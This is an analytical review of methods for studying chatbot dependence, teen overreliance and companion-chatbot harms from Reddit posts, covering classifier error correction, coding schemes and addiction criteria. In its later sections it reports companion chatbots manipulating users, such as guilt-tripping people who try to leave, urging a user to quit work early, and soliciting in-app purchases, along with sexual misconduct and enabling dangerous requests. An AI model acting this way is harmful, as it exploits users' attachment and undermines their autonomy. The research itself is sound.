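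Language models can easily miss teenagers who write formally. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six language models could match answers to three people aged 17, 28 and 45. In one version of the test, GPT-4o, the larger relative of the model in the Reddit studies, identified the 17-year-old's answer in 8 of 42 trials. DeepSeek V4 did so in 4 of 42, and the newer Claude Fable 5 in 33 of 36. The weakest models usually attributed the answer to the 28-year-old, and their stated reasons included its emotional maturity. The test used only one text by one teenager, so it can't provide an error rate for teenagers in general. But if a classifier often makes this mistake, a corpus will lack the teenagers who reflect most carefully on their own chatbot use.

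A classifier can also do well at identifying minors overall but poorly at identifying teenagers. In *TextAge* (2024), a RoBERTa model identified 96% of underage writers when the task was only to separate them from adults. When the task was to sort writers into age bands, it identified 98% of the children but only 11% of the teenagers. The high score for minors may therefore come largely from young children, who are unlikely to write long posts about Character.AI.

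Researchers can instead accept only stated ages. *Adolescence to Adulthood Online* (2026), a study of 13 years of young people's posts on Reddit, inferred age with regular expressions, which are search patterns for phrases such as "I'm 15". Anyone can inspect the patterns, and rerunning them on the same posts gives the same result. The matches still need checking, because a poorly written pattern will also match "I'm 15 minutes late", and the patterns miss anyone who doesn't state their age.

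### Correcting a count for classifier error

Namvarpour and colleagues tested their age classifier on 1,000 posts. They reported an accuracy (the share of all labels that were correct) of 0.908, a precision of 0.954, a recall of 0.740 and a balanced accuracy of 0.862. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so readers can work out the specificity, which the researchers did not report:

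specificity = 2 × 0.862 − 0.740 = 0.984

Accuracy is also an average of recall and specificity, but each counts in proportion to the number of posts it applies to. If *s* is the share of teenagers' posts in the test sample, then:

0.740 × *s* + 0.984 × (1 − *s*) = 0.908, so *s* = 0.076 / 0.244, or about 0.31

About 311 of the 1,000 test posts therefore came from teenagers, according to the labels the researchers treated as correct. The classifier flagged about 230 of these and about 11 of the others, for a total of about 241, or 24% of the test posts. These numbers are also consistent with the reported precision and kappa.

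In this sample the flagged share (24%) is lower than the true share (31%), because the classifier missed many more teenagers than it wrongly added. Researchers who know the recall and specificity can correct for this. The flagged share has two parts, the teenagers' posts that the classifier finds and the other posts that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

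Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which began in medical testing. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for studies in which a language model grades other models' answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. For the test sample, it gives (0.241 + 0.984 − 1) / 0.724, or 0.31, as expected.

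The classifier flagged 6,511 of the 9,884 candidates, a share of 0.659. The share corrected for the classifier's errors is (0.659 + 0.984 − 1) / 0.724, or about 0.89. If that is right, teenagers wrote about 8,800 of the candidates, the classifier missed about 2,300 of those posts, and nearly every post it flagged was by a teenager.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of both samples. Here it runs from about 83% to 95%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the recall estimate, which is based on only about 311 posts.

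### When test scores do not carry over

A share of 89% is hard to believe because the 260 communities include r/ChatGPT, several Replika forums and many communities for sexual content, all of which have plenty of adult members.

The test sample is the likely source of the problem, because the 1,000 test posts were almost certainly not a random sample of the candidates. In a random sample, the classifier should have flagged about 659 posts, give or take 30, but it flagged about 241. Namvarpour and colleagues do not explain, in the main text or the appendix, how they drew the test posts or who labeled them.

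Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of teenagers changes, provided that recall and specificity stay the same. These can change when the posts become easier or harder to classify, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) write in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. Moving a test to a group where the disease is more common would tend to raise recall and lower specificity.

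Something similar could easily happen here, because the keywords favour posts about school, mental health and trouble with chatbots, in which adults may sound like teenagers. Such posts might come from a college student behind on exams, a parent worried about a child, or a user complaining about minors in the community. The classifier may reject 98% of ordinary adult posts but a much smaller share of these. The following table shows the effect, with the reported scores in the first row and assumed values in the others.

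| Recall | Specificity | Teenagers' share of the candidates | Share of flagged posts by teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.984 | 89% | 99.7% |
| 0.74 | 0.80 | 85% | 95% |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 65% | 84% |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 40% | 54% |

In every row the classifier flags 66% of the candidates, so the flagged share can't show which row is closest to the truth. In the last row, nearly half of the "teen relevant" posts come from adults. If that row is right, the seven themes would still describe what people wrote, but they would be much weaker evidence about teenagers.

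Researchers could settle much of this by hand-checking a random sample of 300 of the 6,511 posts. Namvarpour and colleagues checked every flagged post by hand in their earlier r/CharacterAI study, but they don't report doing so in the larger study. Estimating recall would also require a sample of unflagged posts.

The earlier study shows why a small random sample isn't enough. Its test used 100 random posts from a collection in which the model flagged 9%, so the kappa of 0.74 probably depends on about nine flagged posts. The researchers also ran the model five times on the same 100 posts and got almost identical answers, which shows that the labels were repeatable but not that they were correct.

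Comparisons between communities are even less reliable. Suppose teenagers write 50% of the posts in one subreddit and 55% in another. The classifier performs as reported in the first, but its recall is only 0.60 in the second, where teenagers write more formally. It flags 37.8% of posts in the first and 33.7% in the second. Correcting both figures with the reported scores gives estimates of 50% and 44%, which wrongly suggests that teenagers write a smaller share of the posts in the second subreddit.

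In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a reversal of this kind in real data. He used language models to grade two other models' answers to biology questions and applied the same correction to both. The corrected results favored the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler also shows that such errors grow as recall + specificity − 1 gets smaller. He recommends estimating that number separately for each group before comparing the groups.

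### How labeling errors distort later statistics

Studies often use a model's labels in further analysis, for example to test whether teenagers report a problem more often than adults. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that ignoring labeling errors can bias such results even when more than 90% of the labels are correct.

A classifier that relies partly on a post's topic to label its author's age can create a false difference between age groups. In an invented example, a fifth of 1,000 posts by teenagers and a fifth of 1,000 posts by adults mention trouble at school. The classifier labels as teenage 98% of the teenagers' posts that mention such trouble and 85% of their other posts. For the adults' posts, the figures are 15% and 2%. The classifier labels 91.5% of all the posts correctly, but 24.5% of the posts it labels as teenage mention trouble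 at school, compared with 16.1% of the rest. Its errors create this whole difference, and more posts would only make the difference look more certain.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labeling errors by language models lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science studies with 18 language models, collected 13 million labels, and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses for which they already had results from human labels. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and GPT-4o mini did so for 33.1%. Its labels produced a false effect in 28.7% of cases where there was none and missed 32.1% of real effects. When they did show a real effect, the estimate of its size was off by 49% on average.

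These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But Namvarpour and colleagues used one of them, GPT-4o mini, in 2026, so the results are directly relevant to studies like theirs. The risk also varied widely by task, from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks on political ideology and framing. Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between the risk and agreement among human readers, so researchers who study dependence can't assume that a model's labels are safe to use just because their human readers agree with each other.

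Baumann and colleagues also found that researchers could get almost any result they wanted by choosing among models and slightly different prompts. At least one combination produced a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. If a forum study reports only one prompt and one model, readers can't tell whether a different prompt or model would have led to the same conclusion. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts before seeing the results and reporting every combination tried.

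### Using a random hand-labeled sample

The most direct remedy is to label a random sample by hand and use it to correct for the model's errors. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for this in Python and R. Researchers must draw the sample from the posts they want to describe, so that they don't have to rely on error rates measured elsewhere.

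One method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the model's result for all posts and adds the average difference between human and model labels in the sample. Suppose researchers draw 400 of the 9,884 candidates at random. The model flags 260 of them (65%), but human readers think teenagers wrote only 208 (52%). The model's figure for the sample is therefore 13 percentage points too high. Subtracting 13 points from its figure for all candidates, 65.9%, gives a corrected figure of about 53%.

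Adding thousands of model labels to the human labels can make the estimate only slightly more precise. If humans and the model disagree on 80 of the 400 posts, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 4.2 points, compared with about 4.9 points from the 400 human labels alone. The gain grows as the model makes fewer errors.

Design-based supervised learning, a related method, lets researchers label a larger share of some kinds of post than others, as long as they know each post's chance of selection. If they label one in five flagged posts and one in 20 unflagged posts, each error they find among the unflagged posts counts 20 times. The method suits rare harms because a simple random sample might contain almost no relevant posts.

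*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets. Both were usually more accurate than a small set of expert labels alone. The design-based method did better on average, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than the expert labels alone. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, so a study with only 100 hand-labeled posts can't rely on either method.

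In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, the corrections brought false effects down to the expected level but increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. With just 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false effects was around 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. A few hundred carefully read posts may therefore be better evidence of a newly discovered harm than 100,000 posts labeled by a model.

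Some newer work tries to get more out of the same number of human labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that corrections are more efficient when researchers keep the model's probability for each label, such as 0.55 or 0.99, instead of a yes or no. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses the model's labels to choose which texts people should check, and keeps the estimate valid whenever they stop checking. Discarding texts on which the model reports low confidence is riskier. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) warns that this can distort later results when the reported confidence doesn't match how often the model is right.

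Even hand labels of a poster's age record only what a reader inferred from the post. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* offers a method that combines at least three imperfect labels for each text when no correct labels exist. But three readers or models may all mistake the same articulate 17-year-old for an adult. To measure that error, researchers need posts by people whose ages they have checked, which means recruiting teenagers directly.

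## Reading posts closely for signs of dependence

Once researchers have collected relevant posts, they read them closely to learn what the writers went through. Many use thematic analysis, the method Ta and colleagues applied to Replika reviews. A researcher might give a passage about reinstalling an app a week after deleting it the code "going back after quitting", then group that code with others under a theme about loss of control.

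### Codes from the posts or from a theory

Readers can build their codes from the posts (inductive coding) or take them from an existing theory (deductive coding). Inductive coding can pick up unexpected experiences, but two teams may produce quite different codes. Deductive coding makes it easier to compare chatbots with, say, gambling, but readers may notice mainly the experiences the theory covers and force others into its categories. Many studies combine the two. In their study of teenagers on r/CharacterAI, Namvarpour and colleagues coded inductively for why the teenagers started and stopped using chatbots, and applied a theory of addiction to what happened in between.

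Grounded theory is an inductive method for explaining the material as well as listing its themes. Readers compare each new passage with earlier ones that have the same code, revise the codes as they go, and write notes on how the codes relate. They continue until they have a "core category" that connects most of the material.

### Guilt towards Replika, 2017 to 2021

An early study of dependence on a companion chatbot used grounded theory. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) searched r/replika for words about mental health, such as "depressed", "lonely" and "therapist". Their list had no word for addiction or dependence. They found 742 posts and removed six that were duplicates or had no content and 154 that were unrelated to mental health, leaving 582 posts from 500 usernames, written between June 2017 and April 2021.

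Two researchers first coded 90 posts in detail. They developed more general codes from these, eventually more than 70, mostly phrased as actions ("Missing Replika", "Replika making threats"). One researcher then coded every post. Before each weekly meeting, two colleagues independently coded 20 of the same posts, and the three discussed them until they agreed.

Laestadius and colleagues chose emotional dependence as their core category, a term from research on human couples for an excessive attachment that a person keeps up even though the relationship distresses them. They preferred it to "technology dependence" because many users took Replika's point of view and felt obliged to meet its apparent needs. One user felt guilty about not talking to their Replika enough and imagined it sitting by the phone. Another blamed themselves for "raising" a depressed Replika but could not delete it because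 they considered it their best friend. The app encouraged such feelings with messages about being lonely and missing the user.

Scales for dependence on games or social media don't cover guilt towards the product, so researchers who started from one could easily have missed it. The finding is also more convincing because the search terms did not select posts that mentioned dependence. However, the terms included "suicide" and "self h@rm", which selected people in distress. Laestadius and colleagues counted 218 posts with negative or potentially harmful experiences and 144 with positive ones, but these counts can't show the balance among Replika users in general. Most posts also captured a single moment, so the researchers could not trace how dependence developed. Lonely users generally wrote that they had been lonely before they found Replika.

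At the time, Replika combined a GPT-3 language model with scripted dialogue. Companion chatbots have changed a lot since, but later studies found similar attachments among users of newer products. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the account of a person who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made it colder, the person grieved, despite knowing it was not human, and stopped using it. A teenager in the r/CharacterAI study felt they had abandoned their characters by deleting the app.

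By contrast, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports three newer accounts in which people relied on a chatbot precisely because they could not hurt it. Guilt towards the chatbot is therefore one of several routes to dependence. *Frictionless Love* (2026) examines this variety on a larger scale, using 248,830 posts from seven communities. It distinguishes ten roles that a companion may play, on the reasoning that different roles carry different risks.

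### Making and testing a codebook

A codebook defines each code so that different readers apply it the same way. Borderline posts show whether a definition is good enough. For example, Namvarpour and colleagues define one code as quitting for a time and eventually going back, but a reader still has to decide whether it covers a post that only asks how to avoid a relapse.

Shen and colleagues searched for subreddits using words such as "chatbot", "addiction" and "hooked". They used a program to rank each community's posts by how closely they matched a query about addiction, then screened the top 100 by hand. The posts they kept, with up to three popular comments each, gave 794 entries from 14 subreddits. They tested their codebook in several rounds. Three coders drafted it on 50 entries and then coded another 85 independently. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement for more than two raters,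 was 0.69.

The coders then reviewed their disagreements. Many of the difficult entries discussed chatbot addiction in general without saying that the writer had experienced it. The coders decided to count only people's reports about themselves, and kappa rose to 0.78 on a new sample of 78 entries. They divided the remaining 581 entries among themselves. In total, 334 of the 794 entries qualified.

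Agreement probably rose because the new rule removed the hardest cases. That is a legitimate way to improve a codebook when the question is about people's own experience. But one overall score can't show that every code is reliable. Some of the final codebook's 55 themes were so rare that they may not have appeared in the test sample.

Namvarpour and colleagues relied on discussion instead. One researcher developed the codes, met with the team after each round to settle difficult cases, and then applied the final codebook alone to all 318 posts. Their paper reports a kappa for the writers' age but none for these themes. Many qualitative researchers accept a single coder because they see coding as interpretation, which colleagues can improve by debating it. Using a single coder matters more when a paper reports percentages. The coder found relapse in 15 posts (4.7%), but if a second coder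 had rejected five of them, the figure would have been 3.1%.

### What "saturation" means

Researchers often justify the size of a corpus by saying that they reached saturation, the point at which further posts add nothing new. Namvarpour and colleagues use the term in this general sense. Shen and colleagues applied a numerical threshold of 25 entries in a row with no new theme. They did so while coders could still add themes, which matters because no new theme can appear once a codebook is closed, however unusual the posts are.

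A run of 25 entries is enough to find common experiences but not rare ones. If an experience appears in 10% of entries, 25 random entries will all lack it about 7% of the time (0.9^25). If it appears in 2%, they will all lack it about 60% of the time. Shen and colleagues found two entries out of 334 about "relapse dreams", in which a person trying to quit dreams of using the chatbot. A run of 25 would miss both about 86% of the time, so reading all 334 was worthwhile even though the study had reached saturation much earlier.

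Saturation also depends on how researchers find the posts. If they search for "addicted" and "quit" and read the results until they learn nothing new, they have reached saturation only for posts by people who use those words.

### Griffiths' six components in teenagers' posts

The theory Namvarpour and colleagues applied comes from the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who holds that all addictions share six components. In *Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?*, Griffiths (2013) defines each component and argues that any behaviour that has all six counts as an addiction.

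The researchers narrowed 6,133 search results to 5,535, then to 497, and finally to 318 posts from 291 accounts. The table shows how they matched their codes to the components. A post can have several codes.

| Component | Griffiths' definition, in brief | Codes and number of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The activity clashes with other people, with other activities or with the person's own wishes | Frustrated at own use, 60; puts Character.AI first, 40; worried about own use, 27; ashamed, 18; gave up hobbies, 16; others are worried, 10 |
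| Salience | The activity matters more than anything else and dominates the person's thoughts | Attached to bots, 43; obsessive use, 30; replaces emotional attachments, 25; losing relationships, 24; sees bot as companion or real person, 22 |
| Withdrawal | The person feels bad when they can't do it | Upset by updates, 22; tries similar sites, 6; thinks about it after quitting, 5 |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it to get the same effect | Started out innocently, 13; increasing use, 5 |
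| Relapse | The person returns to the old pattern after stopping or cutting down | Went back after quitting, 15 |
| Mood modification | The person uses it for a high, to escape or to feel calm | Improves mood, 13 |

Frustration with one's own use was the most common code, in 18.9% of posts, followed by attachment to the bots in 13.5%. Only 1.6% described increasing use. Some posts described serious trouble. In one, a teenager had stopped answering the friend who introduced them to the app.

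Several codes fit their component loosely. Griffiths defines tolerance as needing more of an activity to get the same effect, but a habit that "started out innocently" may have grown for other reasons, such as a lonely summer. One post coded as increasing use mentions 89 hours of screen time in a week, which is very heavy use but doesn't by itself show an increase. Two thirds of the withdrawal codes are about updates. Crying over a deleted character may well be withdrawal, but annoyance at a new filter could be an ordinary complaint.

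Coders can also place the same experience under different components. Namvarpour and colleagues put attachment to a chatbot under salience, while *Frictionless Love* puts it under tolerance and defines it as escalating use, so the two studies' figures for tolerance aren't comparable. Even within the r/CharacterAI study, only 13 posts are coded as mood modification, but 39 are coded as "coping mechanism" in a separate part of the codebook about why teenagers started. Managing stress with a chatbot could fit either code, so the low count for mood modification may partly reflect how the researchers divided their questions.

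Namvarpour and colleagues also conclude that teenagers who became overreliant were more likely to describe emotional reasons for starting than creative ones. They coded emotional and psychological support 76 times, and creativity and entertainment 18 times. But these 94 codes can cover at most 94 posts, so at least 224 of the 318 posts have no coded reason for starting. The study also had no comparison group of teenagers who hadn't become overreliant, and emotional reasons might be just as common among them.

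### Three types of heavy use

Shen and colleagues used Griffiths' components for symptoms but built their types of addiction from the entries.

| Type | Entries | What people do | Contributing factors that writers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist Roleplay | 125 | Live in fictional worlds, often with several characters | Escape from problems, customisable stories, a history of excessive daydreaming |
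| Pseudosocial Companion | 86 | Treat a chatbot as a partner, friend or relative | Loneliness, constant agreement, messages that make the chatbot seem human |
| Epistemic Rabbit Hole | 13 | Ask one question after another until it harms their work or wellbeing | Curiosity, instant answers |

The other 110 entries had no assigned type. The types overlap, so when a person was both attached to a character and absorbed in its story, the three coders agreed on a primary type. The first type suggests that research focused on companionship overlooks many people who are absorbed in fiction. The 13 entries in the third type show that such cases exist, but they are too few to support many other conclusions.

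One contributing factor, the app's design, can be checked directly. When a user tried to delete a Character.AI account, the app warned that they would lose "the love that we shared". This wording is evidence of the company's design choices, whatever effect it had. Shen and colleagues propose a broader mechanism, the "AI Genie", in which people can get exactly what they want from a chatbot with almost no effort. Many users describe this appeal in their posts, but people who use chatbots without trouble can get what they want just as easily, so it can't by itself explain why some become dependent.

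Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. Salience appeared in 109 of these, conflict in 63, relapse in 45, withdrawal in 38 and mood modification in 28. The coders also added symptoms from outside Griffiths' model, including difficulty managing emotions (47) and changes in thinking, such as worse writing (24). The paper reports salience as 55.3%, its share of the 197 entries with symptoms. Its share of all 334 entries is 32.6%.

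Shen and colleagues noticed people opening more conversations and using chatbots for more purposes, and they suggest that this is a form of tolerance. They did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time to get the same effect, but they cite research in which gamers sought new rewards rather than more hours. They may be right, but people also find more uses for a product because it is useful. If researchers widen a criterion whenever posts fail to meet it, the theory becomes very hard to disprove.

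### From a corpus to a person

All six components of Griffiths' definition appear somewhere in the teenagers' posts, but each could come from a different teenager. The posts therefore don't show that any one teenager meets all six, which the definition requires.

In the published counts, only 13 posts have the code for mood modification, so at most 13 of the 291 account holders can have reported all six components, and the true number could be zero. The six components have 394 codes in total, or about 1.2 per post, and several codes often belong to the same component. A typical post therefore mentions one or two components. Some writers may have had the others and not mentioned them, since nobody asked. The posts can't show whether a particular writer meets the definition.

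A single account can be more informative than totals. One entry in the study by Shen and colleagues describes five of the six components. The writer opens the chatbot whenever they try an old hobby, reinstalls it after every deletion, and feels chest pain when doing anything else. If the account is true, at least one person has most of the components at once. Researchers could show whether such cases are isolated by reporting how many writers describe one component, how many describe two, and so on.

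Both studies risk the circular reasoning that comes with searching for words such as "craving" and "quit". Shen and colleagues searched for "addiction" and kept only people who reported it in themselves, so their corpus was bound to contain conflict and relapse. Griffiths also describes "primary" addicts, who love the activity and have no wish to stop. They would have little reason to write such a post.

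### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Chatbot addiction is not a recognised diagnosis. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* explains that the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5-TR, includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study, while the World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes both gambling and gaming disorder. For gaming disorder, ICD-11 requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued gaming despite harm, typically over 12 months. A single post rarely contains enough information to judge all three criteria and how long they have lasted.

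Víctor Ciudad-Fernández, Cora von Hammerstein and Joël Billieux argued in the journal Addictive Behaviors in 2025 that the evidence did not support a "ChatGPT addiction". According to a newspaper report, Bursa's *Study* (2025), they objected that researchers had adapted their questionnaires from those for alcohol and cocaine. Ciudad-Fernández compared this to diagnosing dance addiction with the criteria for heroin addiction. The three also found no evidence of clinically significant harm in the studies they reviewed, and warned that the label could stigmatise users and lead to needless treatment. The newspaper claimed in its headline that chatbots "are not addictive", but a lack of evidence does not establish that.

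Shen and colleagues reply that their entries provide the missing examples of harm, and that failing to diagnose real problems also hurts people. Their senior author, Dongwook Yoon, complains in the University of British Columbia article *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* that some researchers "deny it's even a real issue". The posts answer part of the criticism, because accounts of skipped classes and lost friendships, unless invented, show that some people's use seriously interferes with their lives.

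They don't answer the objection to the criteria, which evidence from social media supports. In *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025) used two common scales to survey 2,761 adolescents in Spain, whose average age was about 15. Conflict, relapse, withdrawal and mood modification were associated with more depression, anxiety and loneliness. Salience and tolerance were associated with less of all three, and with higher life satisfaction and self-esteem. A survey at one point in time can't show cause, and companion chatbots may differ from social media. But if the same holds for chatbots, salience, the most common symptom in the study by Shen and colleagues, is weak evidence that a person is in trouble. The study's 63 entries about conflict and 45 about relapse would be better evidence.

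Namvarpour and colleagues take a middle position. They use "overreliance" in place of "digital addiction" and avoid calling teenagers addicts, but they still apply an addiction model. They acknowledge that the model may oversimplify the teenagers' emotions, and recommend comparing it with theories of attachment. Namvarpour was firmer in Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, saying that the patterns suggest "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use". That is a fair description of many individual posts, but the presence of all six components of the addiction model across the corpus adds little support for it.

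Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose extending the addiction model to study how intensive chatbot use might contribute to psychosis in vulnerable people. Their paper is a viewpoint article that offers a hypothesis without testing it.

Inconsistent vocabulary makes this harder to settle. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, nearly all based on surveys, and found that researchers often used "addiction", "dependence" and "overreliance" interchangeably. One 2025 paper treated AI dependency as a form of behavioural addiction, while another from that year described dependence as generally less severe than addiction. Some studies of "dependence" measured emotional attachment and others measured how much students relied on AI for their work, so readers have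 to check what each study measured before comparing them.

The label could also affect the help people get. Laestadius and colleagues suggest that help for emotional dependence should resemble help for people in harmful relationships, because users may feel guilty about leaving. Griffiths argues that when a person uses an activity to escape another problem, such as depression, treating that problem should reduce the addictive behaviour. Eighteen of the teenagers' posts fit his account, describing how they used Character.AI less once they had new friends, a partner or other priorities.

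Shen and colleagues found that people's ratings of what helped them differed between roleplay and companion cases. Hobbies or substitutes such as writing and drawing helped in 18 of 19 roleplay cases. Spending more time with other people helped in all four companion cases but in none of the three roleplay cases. Trying to stop or cut down, the most common approach, helped 13 people and did not help 15. These numbers are too small to guide treatment, and someone who reports quitting may start again a week later.

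## Detecting manipulation and harassment from screenshots and reviews

People can describe their own dependence, but harassment and manipulation are things a chatbot does, so researchers need to know what it wrote. People who get unwanted sexual messages usually know it and may complain, but those a chatbot has manipulated may believe they chose freely or that the chatbot was being kind, and so have no reason to report anything.

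*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied which manipulative tactics people notice. The researchers showed eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, to 34 adults under 30 who regularly used chatbots. Participants readily noticed sexualised role-play, false claims of authority and intrusions on privacy, but they often missed flattery and long-windedness or took them for ordinary chatbot behaviour. Users who see only one reply would probably notice less, because they can't compare it with a neutral one.

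*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user ratings of conversations with Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received positive ratings more often than average. This was still true when a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, but positive ratings were much less common than average when the user's actions or value judgments had been affected.

Forum posts overrepresent clumsy manipulation because users report only what they notice. Suppose a chatbot sends an obvious guilt trip to 1,000 users who try to leave and a subtle one to 1,000 others. If 60% notice the obvious message, 10% notice the subtle one, and one in 20 of those who notice writes a post, there will be 30 posts about the obvious message and 5 about the subtle one. Yet the subtle message may keep more users talking.

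Screenshots help because a reader can recognise manipulation that the user missed. In an exchange from r/replika, a user had changed their Replika's outfit but couldn't afford a necklace. Replika asked for one, and the user promised to try. The user didn't complain, but *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the exchange as an example of manipulation, which in its codebook includes persuading people to buy things in the app.

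### Turning screenshots into text

Zhang and colleagues used Pushshift to download six years of posts from r/replika, up to March 2023. The posts included 40,243 images, mostly screenshots of conversations. The researchers extracted the text with Pytesseract, an optical character recognition program, and used a word list to remove clutter such as the name of the phone network. They dropped 4,853 images with no usable text, which left 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users. They kept each excerpt with the post it came from, which often showed how the user had reacted.

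The researchers identified speakers from the app's layout, which puts Replika's messages on the left and the user's on the right. Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) used the same method in *AICompanionBench* on 43,851 conversation snippets posted to r/replika between January 2021 and January 2026. When an image had only one message, they attributed it to Replika. If that message was the user insulting Replika, the corpus would wrongly show Replika insulting the user. Neither team reports how often the software misread a word or confused the speakers. Comparing 200 random images with the extracted text would give a good estimate.

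The average user in the collection by Zhang and colleagues contributed about 3.5 excerpts, so a few prolific posters could have strongly affected the totals. Counting the users who reported each behaviour, as well as the excerpts, would show whether they did.

### Coding what the chatbot did

Zhang and colleagues started with a codebook based on existing lists of AI harms, with categories such as emotional harm, financial loss and loss of agency. Two researchers tried it on 400 excerpts and found that it fitted badly, because it focused on outcomes, which a screenshot rarely shows, and left out problems specific to relationships, such as manipulation and infidelity.

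The two researchers rebuilt the codebook around the chatbot's behaviour, borrowing some categories from research on human relationships. They reached a kappa above 0.67 in every category on a fresh set of 400 excerpts, then divided another 1,200 between them. The final codebook has 13 behaviours in six groups.

| Group | Behaviours and their share of harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Sexual misconduct 16.3%, antisocial behaviour 10%, physical aggression 8% |
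| Breaking the rules of a relationship | Disregard 13.2%, control 6.2%, manipulation 3.5%, infidelity 3% |
| False information | False or misleading claims 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | Verbal abuse 6.4%, biased opinions 3% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | Substance abuse 4.5%, self-harm and suicide 2.9% |
| Privacy violations | Real or implied spying on the user 4.1% |

Control differs from manipulation in being open rather than covert. When a user asked whether to leave work early, Replika told them they should, because they wanted to spend more time with it. The researchers coded this reply as control.

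The percentages are shares of the 10,314 harmful instances. Sexual misconduct appears in 1,678 of them, or 4.7% of all 35,390 excerpts. Neither kind of percentage shows how common these harms are in chatbot use, because users chose which moments to post.

Coding behaviour lets researchers classify an excerpt without knowing how the user felt, but it also counts trivial and serious cases together. False information is the largest category, and one example is Replika mistaking the French Open for a golf tournament. *Frictionless Love* instead uses a language model to complete a sentence about how the AI harmed the post's author. In an example from its prompt, a user writes that romantic role-play has stopped working on ChatGPT, and the completed sentence is that the AI "caused anxiety". This records an outcome, but it doesn't distinguish between a chatbot frightening someone and a feature disappearing.

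Zhang and colleagues also classify the chatbot's role by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part.

| | Chatbot takes part directly | Chatbot encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot starts it | Perpetrator: insults the user without provocation | Instigator: brings up drug use and makes it sound appealing |
| User starts it | Facilitator: offers to help a user who wants to drink heavily | Enabler: agrees with a user who praises the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler |

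The roles suggest different remedies. A developer might correct a chatbot that acts as a perpetrator by changing its training data, but a chatbot that acts as an enabler needs to detect when a user's request is dangerous. The researchers don't report how often each role occurred.

### Why the model found more harm than the human readers

Of the 2,000 excerpts that people read, 454 (22.7%) contained harmful behaviour. GPT-4o classified the other 33,390, and the final total was 10,371 harmful excerpts out of 35,390 (29.3%).

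Chance doesn't explain the gap. If 29.3% of the whole collection were harmful, a random sample of 2,000 should contain about 586 harmful excerpts, give or take 40. The human readers found 132 fewer.

The likeliest explanation is that GPT-4o flagged harmless excerpts. If the total includes the 454 found by hand, the model flagged 9,917 of its 33,390 excerpts, or 29.7%. Suppose the true share there was 22.7%. Even if the model missed nothing, about 24% of the excerpts it flagged would be harmless. If it found only 85% of the harmful ones, about 35% of its flags would be wrong:

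correct flags = 0.85 × 22.7% = 19.3% of excerpts

wrong flags = 29.7% − 19.3% = 10.4% of excerpts

10.4 / 29.7 = 0.35

The human readers could also have been too strict, or have missed harm that the model caught. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the same 2,000 excerpts but report only the agreement, a kappa of 0.66. They don't report how many excerpts it flagged, which would show whether it consistently found more harm than people did. They also checked 30 flagged excerpts from each category by hand and report a kappa of 0.75, but not the share that were truly harmful.

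Ren and colleagues provide more direct evidence of over-flagging. They tested 20 language models on 2,123 Replika conversations, including 465 that a human reader had judged harmless. GPT-4o labeled 25% of the harmless conversations as harmful. These were difficult cases that several smaller models had already flagged, so its error rate on ordinary conversations may be lower. But an error rate of only about 9 to 13% would be enough to explain the gap in the study by Zhang and colleagues. False positive rates ranged from 3% to 90% across the 20 models.

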